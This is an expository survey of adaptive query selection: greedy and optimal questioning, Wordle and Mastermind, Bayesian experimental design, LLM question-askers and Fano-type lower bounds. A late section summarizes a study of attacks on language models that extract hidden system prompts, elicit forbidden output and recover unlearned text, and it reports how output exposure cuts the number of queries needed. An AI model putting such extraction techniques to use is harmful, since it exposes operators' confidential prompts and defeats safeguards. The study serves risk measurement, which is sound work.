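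The proof starts from the fact that, at any moment, the best strategy's k queries would close the gap between the greedy questioner's score and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one query available now must close 1/k of that gap on average, and the greedy questioner picks a query at least that good. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is always less than 1/e. With twice the budget, a greedy questioner is guaranteed at least 86% of what the best strategy achieves with the original budget, and three times the budget guarantees at least 95%.

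Information gain does not always satisfy the condition. The exclusive-or violates it, since B provides 0 bits before A is answered and 1 bit afterward. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use the same two bits to show that information gain can have increasing returns even for fixed lists.

Sums behave similarly. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) considers a target that is the sum of several independent quantities plus some noise, all normally distributed. Measuring one quantity removes some of the variation that obscured the effect of the others. If there are two quantities, and they and the noise all have the same variance, the first measurement gains 0.29 bits about the total and the second gains 0.50.

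Krause and Guestrin also prove that information gain has diminishing returns for fixed lists of questions if the questioner wants to know the secret itself and the answers are independent once the secret is fixed. Choosing the list greedily then guarantees at least 63% of the information in the best list of the same length.

This does not carry over to adaptive strategies, because a surprising answer can make the questioner less certain and so make the next query more useful. Suppose a secret bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and a query reports it correctly nine times in ten. The query is worth 0.21 bits. If the answer is 0, the two values become equally likely, and asking again is worth 0.53 bits. Averaged over both answers, the second query is worth only 0.12 bits, less than the first. But adaptive submodularity requires that the value not rise after *any* answer, and here it more than doubles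 after one of them. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, a paper on inferring people's preferences, gives this as the reason the 63% guarantee no longer holds once the questioner sees each answer before choosing the next query.

The problem changes if the questioner cares only about guessing correctly. If the only available query is C, which is right with probability 0.6, one answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.6. A second answer leaves it at 0.6, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it. A third raises it to 0.648. A greedy questioner would see no reason to ask the second question and might never reach the third. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of information for a decision can behave this way even when the answers are independent given the secret, because it may take several observations to change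 a decision.

Changing the score can restore the guarantee. Golovin and Krause show that when answers are noiseless, the total prior probability of the secrets ruled out so far is adaptive submodular. A questioner who greedily maximizes this total is guaranteed at least 63% of the best achievable value, but the guarantee applies to probability ruled out, not bits gained.

In the exclusive-or example, a greedy questioner who measured entropy over the *pair* of bits would immediately ask about A and B, since each answer gives 1 bit about the pair. In other problems, though, this questioner might use queries on parts of the hidden state that don't matter. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) shows that greedy information gain can perform poorly when the questioner needs only the hidden state's class, and gives another greedy rule whose expected cost is provably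 competitive with the best strategy's.

Greedy selection can still perform well without a guarantee. Bingham compared greedy choices with exact solutions in 4,000 small problems where each query had a cost, and found that greedy did almost as well. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy information gain is near-optimal for some noisy problems, even when repeating a query repeats the same error. The proof requires the possible answers to remain sufficiently distinct despite the noise, and the paper includes examples where they do not and greedy therefore picks uninformative queries.

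Diminishing returns also reduce the need to adapt after every answer, so a questioner can send queries in batches and adapt only between them. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) shows that when the aim is to reach a target score at the lowest cost, this approach can come within a logarithmic factor of the fully adaptive optimum, using a number of batches that grows only as a power of a logarithm.

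### Reaching a goal with the fewest queries

Instead of working within a fixed budget, a questioner may want to reach a target score at the lowest expected cost. In *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, Harris and Nagarajan (2024) recount how the guarantee for this case has needed repeated correction. Golovin and Krause first claimed that the greedy strategy costs at most 1 + ln Q times the optimum, where Q is the target and scores are whole numbers. In 2017, Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof. Golovin and Krause replaced the bound with its square, (1 + ln Q)², which Harris and Nagarajan then disproved.

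Their counterexample has a target of 1, where the squared bound would imply that greedy is optimal. Four hidden bits are each 0 or 1, and the questioner succeeds by getting one positive answer. Query a checks whether bit 1 or bit 2 is a 1, query b checks bits 3 and 4, and query c checks bits 1 and 3. Another query has a higher cost but always gives a positive answer. The best plan starts with a and b, which together cover all four bits. Query c looks just as good at the start, but a greedy questioner who begins with it may then need both a and b to check the remaining bits. With suitable probabilities, greedy's average cost is 1.15 times the optimum. A computer search found a more complicated case with a ratio of 1.3.

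A weaker bound of 4(1 + ln Q), from *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022), still holds, but it is very loose in practice. With 2,315 equally likely secrets, it allows greedy to use about 35 times as many queries as necessary to rule out all but one. In the nine test problems for which the paper lists results, greedy's cost was within 4% of a lower bound on the best possible cost.

### Exact and greedy play in Mastermind and Wordle

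Two guessing games are small enough to solve exactly, and they show how close a greedy strategy can come to the optimal one. In the standard version of Mastermind, one player chooses a code of four pegs in six colours, so there are 1,296 possible codes. The other player guesses codes, and after each guess learns how many pegs have the right colour in the right place and how many more have a right colour in the wrong place.

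Donald Knuth (1977), in *The Computer as Master Mind*, gave a strategy that always finds the code within five guesses. It looks only one step ahead, choosing the guess that leaves the fewest possible codes after the least helpful answer. It takes 4.476 guesses on average. In 1993, Kenji Koyama and Tony Lai used an exhaustive search to find the lowest possible average, 4.340, with a strategy that occasionally needs a sixth guess.

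Barteld Kooi compared several one-step rules in 2005. Choosing the guess with the largest information gain took an average of 4.415 guesses, 1.7% above the optimum. Choosing the guess with the largest number of possible answers did better, with an average of 4.373. When all codes are equally likely and the answers are truthful, this second rule is also greedy, but it maximizes the chance of naming the code correctly after the next answer instead of the information gain.

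In Wordle, the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word. After each guess, the game marks every letter as correct, present elsewhere in the word, or absent. The original version had 2,315 possible answers and allowed 12,972 words as guesses. In *An Exact and Interpretable Solution to Wordle*, Bertsimas and Paskov described the game as a Markov decision process and solved it exactly by dynamic programming, the general method that includes backward induction. They kept the computation manageable by discarding branches that cannot contain the best strategy (pruning). According to the summary in *Semantic, Orthographic, and Phonological Biases in Humans' Wordle Gameplay* (2024), the best strategy opens with SALET, takes 3.421 guesses on average, and never loses.

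*On Optimal Strategies for Wordle and General Guessing Games* (2023) reaches the same answer by a different method. It starts with a good strategy that uses 7,920 guesses in total across all 2,315 words, then computes a lower bound on the total for each opening word and discards those that cannot match it. This leaves only SALET, with a lower bound of 7,919. Another round of computation raises that bound to 7,920, which proves that the strategy is optimal.

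The greedy strategy opens with SOARE, the word with the largest immediate information gain. *Effective Wordle Heuristics* (2024) lists the strategy's average as 3.476 guesses, 1.6% above the optimum. Exact planning saves about one guess every 18 games and reduces the worst case from six guesses to five.

Both games suit greedy play because the answers are truthful, the player wants the whole secret, and nearly every sensible guess rules something out by itself. Neither game contains a pair of guesses like A and B in the exclusive-or example, where each is useless without the other.

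## Why exact planning becomes infeasible and what replaces it

Mastermind and Wordle are small enough for a computer to account for every position that matters. In larger problems, the tree of beliefs soon becomes too large for any computer to search, so the questioner has to approximate. Statisticians developed most of these approximations for planning scientific experiments, and researchers have since adapted some of them to language models that ask questions.

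### How fast the tree grows

Boreale and Pampaloni calculate that the full tree for l queries contains fewer than

(number of answers × number of queries)ˡ⁺¹

beliefs. Each belief is a list with one probability for every secret, so the memory and running time grow in proportion to this number multiplied by the number of secrets.

In the hospital example with exact ages, there are 12 possible answers, 3 kinds of question and 2 steps. The formula gives 36³, or 46,656 beliefs of ten numbers each, which a computer can handle easily. Noisy ages add four possible answers and raise the figure to about 110,000. Both figures are overestimates, because the formula counts every answer as possible after every question, even though asking for a ZIP code never returns an age. With exact ages, the tree has only 63 beliefs.

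Exact planning becomes infeasible when questions are free text. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible inputs of 20 tokens. The root of the tree alone would need a branch for each, which is more branches than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Most of these inputs are gibberish, but ten sensible choices for each token would still leave 10²⁰. If the secret is also a text of 20 tokens, the questioner cannot even write down a prior probability for every possible secret.

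A long horizon makes exact planning difficult even when the list of queries is short. Suppose a questioner has ten yes/no questions, receives noisy answers and can make 20 queries. The formula gives 20²¹, or about 2 × 10²⁷ beliefs. Many of these are duplicates, because a belief depends only on how many times each question has received each answer if the answers are independent. That leaves at most 1.4 × 10¹¹ different beliefs. If the answers are always truthful, there are at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, because each question is unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no". But with 100 truthfully answered questions and enough queries to ask them all, the same calculation gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

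### What the hardness results rule out

Three results from complexity theory limit our hopes of finding a cleverer algorithm that avoids searching the tree. Two of them use the class NP, which contains the problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Few computer scientists believe that such an algorithm exists.

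Boreale and Pampaloni prove that choosing even a single query is NP-hard when a compact formula describes the system in place of full tables. Their proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Take any such formula and build a system around it:

1. The secret is one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1.
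2. A query is an assignment of true and false to the variables.
3. If the assignment makes the formula true, the system returns the secret bit. Otherwise it returns 0.

Sending an assignment that satisfies the formula reveals the secret and gains 1 bit, but if no such assignment exists, every query returns 0 and gains nothing. Anyone who could always tell whether a useful query exists could therefore solve every satisfiability problem.

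The difficulty comes from the number of queries. A formula with 100 variables fits on a page but permits 2¹⁰⁰ queries. If someone supplied the full tables, a planner could check the queries one by one, in time proportional to the size of the tables. A language model is more like the formula than the tables, because one file of parameters determines its answer probabilities for an enormous number of inputs. Neural networks can represent logical formulas, so the theorem makes it very unlikely that any efficient method finds the most informative input for *every* network. The theorem does not establish how hard a particular network is to question.

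Even with full tables, planning remains hard when the questioner needs many queries. In 1976, Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest showed that it is NP-hard to find the decision tree that identifies an object with the fewest yes/no tests on average, even when the result of every test is known for every possible object. This result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the exact solution of Wordle. It also does not rule out good approximations, including greedy strategies with a performance guarantee. If the horizon is fixed at two or three queries, backward induction on full tables remains efficient because the exponent in the size of the tree stays constant.

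Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved a stronger result in 1987 for decision processes with a hidden state, such as the robot that is unsure which corridor it is in. Planning over a finite horizon in these processes is *PSPACE-complete*, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. They also showed that planning is efficient when the decision-maker can see the state. Treating the belief as the state therefore lets a planner use the mathematics of the visible case, but it doesn't make the computation efficient.

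But their result allows the hidden state to change. A fixed secret may be easier to plan for, and almost certainly is when the answers are truthful. In that case each secret follows a single path through the strategy tree, so a strategy for n secrets has at most n leaves. Its performance is therefore easy to check, which puts the problem in NP.

### Planning only a few steps ahead

*Bayesian experimental design* is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing experiments by how much the experimenter can expect to learn from them. Dennis Lindley proposed expected information gain as the criterion in 1956. In this field, a query is called a "design", a strategy is called a "policy" and a greedy choice is called "myopic".

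Greedy choice is the simplest substitute for full planning. With ten possible questions and 20 queries, it takes 200 evaluations, one for each question at each step. It relies on the same five assumptions and differs only in that it doesn't look ahead, so it fails on problems like the exclusive-or.

*Limited lookahead* is a compromise in which the questioner performs backward induction over only the next two or three queries, asks the first, and plans again after the answer. This would solve the exclusive-or of two bits but not of ten. Each additional step multiplies the computation by up to the number of queries times the number of answers, so the lookahead usually has to be short.

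Even the gain from one query can be hard to compute when there are too many secrets to list. The planner then has to estimate it from samples, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that the usual estimates are noisy and biased. The bias arises because the calculation takes the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a sampled average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true one. Noise also misleads a planner who compares many queries, because the query with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose value the samples overstate.

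### Backward induction with estimated values

Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, keep the recursion but do not calculate the value of every belief. They calculate it for a sample of beliefs and fit a formula that estimates the rest:

1. Simulate many complete experiments with randomly chosen queries, and record the beliefs that arise.
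2. Starting with the last stage, calculate the best achievable value for each recorded belief. The formula already fitted for the following stage supplies the value of what comes next.
3. Fit a formula to these values, then move back one stage and repeat.
4. Use the resulting strategy to simulate more experiments, and fit the formulas again.

Random queries may lead to beliefs that a good strategy would never reach, so the fourth step uses new simulations to concentrate the fitting on beliefs that are more likely to matter. The formulas are simple combinations of a few features of the belief, such as its mean and the logarithm of its variance.

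During the real experiment, the questioner chooses the query with the highest total of immediate reward and estimated future value. The questioner searches only one step ahead, but the choice isn't greedy because the estimate accounts for all the later steps. The computation required grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

Huan and Marzouk first tested the method on a problem with a known exact solution. The experimenter makes two noisy measurements of an unknown number and chooses a setting for each. The reward combines information gain with a penalty for missing a target level of uncertainty. The best possible expected reward is 0.783, and the fitted strategies averaged between 0.74 and 0.78 over 1,000 simulated runs. The random strategy used for the first simulations scored −8.5. The final uncertainty in this problem depends only on the settings, so settings chosen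 in advance do as well as an adaptive strategy, and the test measures only how accurate the approximation is.

A second problem shows the benefit of looking ahead. A vehicle on a line measures the concentration of a chemical in the air to locate its source. The vehicle starts at position 5.5, the source is probably within a few units of 0, and the vehicle can move at most 3 units before each of two measurements. The air is still during the first measurement, but wind then carries the plume 10 units to the right. A greedy planner usually sends the vehicle left, towards the plume. By the second measurement, the plume's centre is near 10 and the vehicle is too far away. A planner that looks ahead can account for the wind from the start, and Huan and Marzouk found that it did better.

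Their method does not require finite lists, so the unknown quantity, the settings and the measurements can all vary continuously. The experimenter must still know the probability of every measurement. The fitted formula introduces a new source of error, and because each stage relies on the estimates for the stage after it, errors accumulate on the way back to the first query, possibly exponentially. Storing beliefs as probabilities on a grid of points also becomes impractical with more than one or two unknown numbers.

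### Strategies trained in advance

Instead of estimating values, a planner can train a strategy directly. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network before the experiment begins to take the past queries and answers as input and output the next query. During the experiment, the network produces each query in milliseconds, with no planning between answers. Foster and colleagues report that it outperformed alternative strategies on several problems.

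Training rewards the network for the information gained over the whole sequence, so it can learn to choose a question that is useful only later. *MD-BED* (2026) explains that this total can be evaluated from the probabilities of the answers alone, without working out the value of each intermediate belief.

Like Huan and Marzouk's method, this one can handle secrets and queries too numerous to list, but it needs a good model of how answers depend on the secret. If the real system behaves differently from that model, the network has trained for the wrong experiment. Training can also produce a mediocre strategy, and it maximizes an approximation to the information gain because the exact value takes too much computation.

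*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites several later methods that address some of these weaknesses. One, Implicit Deep Adaptive Design, needs only a simulator that generates answers, not a formula for their probabilities. Another, Step-DAD, keeps adjusting the strategy during the experiment.

### Using a language model as the planner's model of the world

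In a game of 20 Questions, nobody has a table showing how likely a "yes" is for every question about every celebrity. A language model can provide a rough substitute by generating possible secrets and questions and predicting how someone would answer. The planner can then work without complete lists or known answer probabilities, but any of the model's suggestions or predictions can be wrong.

Language models are also unreliable at keeping track of evidence on their own. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o between 2 and 100 random examples of a hidden rule, which was a short program, a formal language or an equation. It stopped improving after about ten examples, while a Bayesian algorithm kept improving. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own inputs. It gained less when it only read the results of inputs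 chosen in an earlier run, so part of the benefit came from testing its own hypotheses.

#### Looking three questions ahead

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with limited lookahead in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*. The model proposes several questions and, for each one, sorts the remaining possibilities by whether the answer would be "yes" or "no". It then proposes follow-up questions for both groups, up to three steps ahead. The method scores each question with a version of information gain that favours even splits, passes the scores back up the tree of questions and asks the question with the highest total.

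The tasks were 20 Questions, technical troubleshooting, and a simplified form of medical diagnosis. The baseline simply prompted the same model for its next question. The table gives the percentage of cases that GPT-4 solved, with and without a list of the possible answers.

| Task | List, direct prompting | List, lookahead | No list, direct prompting | No list, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, common items | 50.5 | 71.2 | 48.6 | 55.3 |
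| 20 Questions, larger set of things | 30.5 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 91.3 | 97.0 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| Diagnosis, 15 types of disease | 72.3 | 88.0 | 45.7 | 67.4 |
| Troubleshooting | 43.7 | 67.3 | 38.4 | 43.5 |

Lookahead helped on every task. Hu and colleagues report an average improvement of 38.1% across five models, measured relative to the baseline's success rate, not in percentage points. But giving the model the list of possibilities could matter more than planning. On the task with five possible diseases, GPT-4 solved 91.3% of cases with the list but no planning, compared with 49.1% with planning but no list. On the other four tasks, the success rates for these two conditions were within five percentage points of each other.

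After each simulated answer, the method uses the average value of all the proposed follow-up questions, whereas backward induction would use the value of the best one. When Hu and colleagues used the maximum instead, GPT-4's success rate fell from 71.2% to 63.7% on common items and from 67.3% to 62.6% on troubleshooting. They suggest that the maximum neglects exploration. Another possible reason is that the scores are unreliable, so the highest one is often too high.

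Sorting possibilities into "yes" and "no" groups also introduces an error. Hu and colleagues give the example of a patient who has no fever but may still have COVID-19. A method that permanently eliminates the disease after that answer cannot reach the correct diagnosis if the patient has it.

#### Better beliefs with one-step choice

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) looks only one question ahead but tracks the questioner's beliefs more carefully. The language model suggests possible secrets, and a filter removes any that contradict earlier answers. The model then suggests questions, and the method asks the one with the largest estimated information gain.

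To estimate the gain, it uses a second formula that is equivalent to the fall in entropy about the secret:

information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the secret were known

For the noisy question "above 4?", this gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, as before. The second formula is convenient because the answer may have only two possible values even when the secret could be almost anything. It also penalizes questions whose answers are unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the secret. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a game about guessing a famous person. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the questioner knew who the person was. The question therefore gains 0.01 bits, compared with 0.80 bits for asking whether the person is European.

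*BED-LLM* tested six language models on 20 Questions, using lists of 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things that the questioner could not see. Its method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Most even split of the possible secrets | 83% | 63% | 40% |
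| Full *BED-LLM* method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| *BED-LLM* with the model's unfiltered beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Without the filter and the other steps that correct the model's beliefs, the method did worse than direct prompting on animals and things. GPT-4o often suggested secrets that earlier answers had ruled out, and it became too confident in a few candidates. A planner that starts from such beliefs chooses questions that separate the wrong candidates.

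Choudhury and colleagues regard the even-split rule as a version of the objective in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*. Their comparison uses the rule without three-step lookahead, so it doesn't show whether planning further ahead would improve *BED-LLM*.

A second task had no clear list of secrets, even in principle. The questioner asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten. Across 200 users, *BED-LLM* produced better-rated recommendations than direct prompting, but the improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions. The improvement was clearest when different kinds of language model played the questioner and the user. This is encouraging for real use, where the questioner's predictions will not match the person exactly.

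#### Working out a hidden program

In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) apply one-step planning to a secret Python function. The questioner chooses an input, sees the function's output and tries to reconstruct the function. A language model writes candidate programs, and the probabilities it assigns to them determine the prior.

In this task the answer probabilities are easy to obtain, because running a candidate program on an input shows what it would return. But there are infinitely many programs and inputs, so Chan and Cotterell draw a finite sample of inputs and group together programs that return the same outputs on all of them. The method repeatedly queries the input whose output should reveal most about which group contains the hidden function, and stops when one group has a probability above one half.

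The evaluation used a benchmark of 1,114 functions and allowed at most 30 examples for each, including one or ten supplied at the start. The baseline was a language model that chose its own inputs and stopped when it was confident. It also had two chances to check whether a complete candidate program was correct, which the new method did not have.

The planned method was more accurate for five of the six language models. Olmo3-7B improved most, from 11.3% to 33.2% when it started with ten examples. The number of examples needed fell most for Qwen2.5-7B, from 19.5 to 9.0 in total when it started with one. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest accuracy, at 41.5%. Planning lowered Ministral-8B's accuracy from 23.9% to 17.0% with one starting example and from 26.4% to 22.6% with ten.

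Choosing inputs by information gain mainly reduced the number of queries. Each answer was guaranteed to provide between 0.70 and 0.99 bits, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 when the method chose inputs at random or for variety. Final accuracy was about the same under all these rules.

With a larger input sample, the method finds the right group of programs less often, but a program from that group is more likely to be correct. A small sample puts programs that behave differently on other inputs into the same group, so the method can choose the right group and still return a wrong program.

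The prior limits accuracy more than the choice of questions does. Chan and Cotterell prove that, even with exact calculations, the method returns the wrong group whenever that group fits every answer so far and has a higher prior probability than the true one. This is common with language models because they are overconfident. For all six models, the group that initially looked most likely contained the hidden function far less often than its probability implied.

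## How many queries any strategy needs

One can often prove that every strategy needs at least a certain number of queries, even when nobody can compute the best strategy. The proof compares the number of bits the questioner must learn with the maximum number that one answer can provide.

### Fano's inequality

The usual tool is an inequality that Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain it in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* by asking how much uncertainty can remain after the questioner makes a final guess.

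Suppose there are K equally likely secrets and the guess is wrong with probability ε. Finding out whether the guess is right resolves at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, finding out which other secret is the true one resolves at most log₂ K bits, and this happens only a fraction ε of the time. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K bits. The questioner started with log₂ K bits of uncertainty, so the answers must have provided at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits. If no answer can provide more than C bits on average, the number of queries N satisfies

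N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) ÷ C

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely secrets, the questioner may be wrong 10% of the time, and each answer provides at most half a bit, which is about what a yes/no answer provides if it is wrong 11% of the time. The questioner starts with 13.29 bits of uncertainty. Nine tenths of that is 11.96, and subtracting 1 leaves 10.96 bits to learn, which takes at least 22 answers. The 1 in the formula is a convenient overestimate, and the exact value raises the minimum to 23.

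A questioner who needs only an approximate value for the secret has less to learn. If a guess counts as correct whenever the secret is among the 100 values nearest to it, Scarlett and Cevher's version for approximate recovery replaces K with K/100. This lowers the minimum in the example from 22 answers to 10.

A strategy can need more queries than the bound. A Mastermind guess has 14 possible answers, so no answer can provide more than log₂ 14, or 3.81 bits. Identifying one of 1,296 codes with certainty takes 10.34 bits, so the player needs at least three answers. Knuth's strategy needs up to four before the player knows the code, because no guess makes all 14 answers equally likely.

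Practical methods may need even more queries. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, applied the same kind of reasoning to software that queries a black-box model to find which parts of an input affected its output. They found that the standard methods failed over a range of query budgets that were large enough in theory.

### Why the prior is not enough

C has to be the largest gain from any permitted query at any belief the questioner might reach. The largest gain at the prior is easier to calculate, but an adaptive questioner can beat a bound based on it.

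Suppose one of 128 boxes contains a slip of paper with one of 1,024 codes on it, and all combinations are equally likely. To learn both the box and the code, the questioner needs 7 + 10 = 17 bits. Each query can either ask a yes/no question about the box number or open one box. At the start, the best yes/no question gains 1 bit, while opening a box gains only 0.14 bits on average because the box is probably empty. Eight queries are enough, because seven yes/no questions find the box and opening it then gains the other 10 bits. Dividing 17 bits by the 1 bit gained by the best first query gives 17 queries, which overestimates the minimum because a later query can gain more than the first.

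Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, avoid this mistake by taking the maximum over all queries and all beliefs. In the example, C is then slightly more than 10 bits, so the questioner needs at least two queries. This bound is true but weak, because it is calculated as if every query could be as informative as the last one. Naghshvar and Javidi point out that the same argument works for any measure of uncertainty. The number of queries needed is at least the required reduction divided by the largest reduction that one query can achieve.

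For a fixed list of queries, the largest gain at the prior is enough if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed. Scarlett and Cevher warn that this changes when the questioner adapts, because secrets that were equally likely at first may not be when the questioner chooses a later query. Karakaya and Ercetin state their limit for adaptive strategies as well, but their proof does not cover a case like the boxes because they take the maximum only over queries.

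A safe value for C is the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which can be calculated without knowing the secret or the prior. For a model that returns one of ten labels, it is 3.32 bits. For a model that returns text, it is too large to be useful. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could in principle contain 1,561 bits, so the bound shows only that identifying one of 10,000 secrets takes at least one query.

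### The cost of being nearly certain

For a yes/no secret, the formula gives a negative number and so says nothing. Scarlett and Cevher recommend a more exact version for this case:

N ≥ (1 − H₂(ε)) ÷ C

Here H₂(ε) is the entropy of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability ε. This version never requires more than 1/C queries, however small the allowed error. This is correct when the answers are truthful, because one truthful answer to the right question settles a yes/no secret with no error.

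When answers are noisy, the number of queries actually needed keeps growing as the allowed error shrinks. Suppose the only available query asks for the secret bit, both values are equally likely, and each answer independently has a one in ten chance of being wrong. Each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information about the secret.

| Allowed error | Fano's bound | Answers needed with a fixed budget | Average number if the questioner can stop early |
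|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 | 5 | 3.74 |
| One in a million | 2 | 23 | 8.75 |

A questioner with a fixed budget takes a majority vote. A questioner who can stop early does so once one answer leads the other by a set margin (1, 3 or 7 in the three rows). This procedure is called a sequential probability ratio test.

Entropy doesn't reflect this growth because a questioner who is 99% sure has only 0.08 bits left to learn, yet still needs several more answers to reach near-certainty. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true value by 9, and each wrong one divides them by 9, so the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 2.54 bits per answer. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the answer probabilities under the two values of the secret, written D below. Unlike information gain, it doesn't shrink as the questioner becomes more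 certain.

*Active hypothesis testing* is the study of how to choose noisy queries when the questioner also decides when to stop. *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1959) proposed an adaptive rule that finds the secret that currently looks most likely, then chooses the queries that best distinguish it from the alternatives. Chernoff defined the total loss as the number of queries plus a penalty for a wrong final answer. As the penalty grows, the ratio of this rule's loss to the lowest possible loss approaches 1. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended the result to problems with infinitely many possible secrets.

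Naghshvar and Javidi's objection is that Chernoff's analysis neglects the number of secrets. Their own lower bound includes both the number of secrets and the required reliability. For many equally likely secrets and a small error, and leaving out constants, it says that the average number of queries is at least about

log₂ K ÷ I_max + log₂(1/ε) ÷ D_max

I_max is the largest information gain at any belief, and D_max is the largest divergence between the answer probabilities of any two secrets. The first term is the number of queries needed to find the likely secret, and the second is the number needed to confirm it. With 10,000 secrets and yes/no answers that are wrong one time in ten, the first term is 25 queries. The second is 2.6 for an error of 1% and 7.9 for an error of one in a million, so reducing the error that far adds only about five queries.

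The bound with the second term assumes that no single answer can rule out a secret completely. If an answer can, D_max is infinite and the second term, which counts the queries needed for confirmation, becomes zero.

The formula has the same form as a limit that Marat Burnashev proved for sending messages over a noisy line when the sender can see what the receiver gets. *Extrinsic Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2013) recounts that a two-phase method achieves Burnashev's limit. But the sender knows the message and can use it to choose each signal, while a questioner has to choose queries without knowing the secret. Naghshvar and Javidi therefore cannot show that a questioner can always reach their bound, though they can show it for one kind of noisy search, in which the noise doesn't depend on how large an area the questioner checks.

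When some queries cost more than others, the total cost matters more than the number of queries. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds that the expected cost still grows with log(1/ε), now divided by the expected information per unit of cost.

### Leakage and query counts in seven language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to turn this kind of bound into a practical measure of risk for language models. They wanted a developer to be able to calculate how much easier an attack becomes when a service shows more of the model's output. Their formula for the minimum number of queries is

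log₂(1/ε) ÷ I

where I is the information that one reply provides about the attacker's target.

The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The three tasks were to obtain forbidden output, to recover text that the researchers had tried to make the model forget, and to recover a hidden system prompt taken from a public collection. An attempt to recover the system prompt succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of one text appears in the same order in another. The attacker could make up to 2,000 queries.

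The attacker saw the reply alone or with the model's reasoning text, token probabilities, or both. Some attacks were adaptive and others were not.

To estimate I, Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to score how well a reply matched a label for whether the attack had succeeded. If the network can distinguish genuine pairs from mismatched ones, the reply must contain information about the label, and the network's performance gives a lower bound on how much. They calculated three such bounds and used the highest.

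They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, so that doubling the leakage halves the queries, the points lie on a line with a slope of −1. The table shows the slopes averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | Adaptive attacks | Non-adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
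| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1. Their table shows one exception, a DeepSeek-R1 task with a p-value of 0.039, but chance would produce about one such result in 21 separate tests.

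Attackers needed far fewer queries when they saw more of the output. They needed roughly a thousand when they saw only the reply, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the reasoning text. Making the output less random reduced the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries, while the slope stayed near −1.

### Does the formula give a true minimum?

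For a yes/no target, Kaneko and Baldwin's formula does not always give the true minimum number of queries. If answers are truthful, one query reveals the full bit, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for an error of 1%. For the noisy bit in the earlier table, it gives minimums of 7, 13 and 38 answers, but 1, 5 and 23 are enough.

The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin show that the uncertainty left after N queries is at least H(T) − N·I, where H(T) is the target's initial entropy. They also state that this uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε). Together, these bounds imply that N·I is greater than H(T) − log₂(1/ε). Kaneko and Baldwin instead conclude that N·I is at least log₂(1/ε), which does not follow.

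For targets with many possible values, they derive Fano's bound and then replace its numerator with log₂(1/ε), which is smaller when K is large enough. This step is valid but makes the bound much weaker, reducing the minimum from 22 queries to 7 in the example with 10,000 secrets. Their theorem also takes the maximum leakage over queries but not over beliefs, so the boxes example applies to it.

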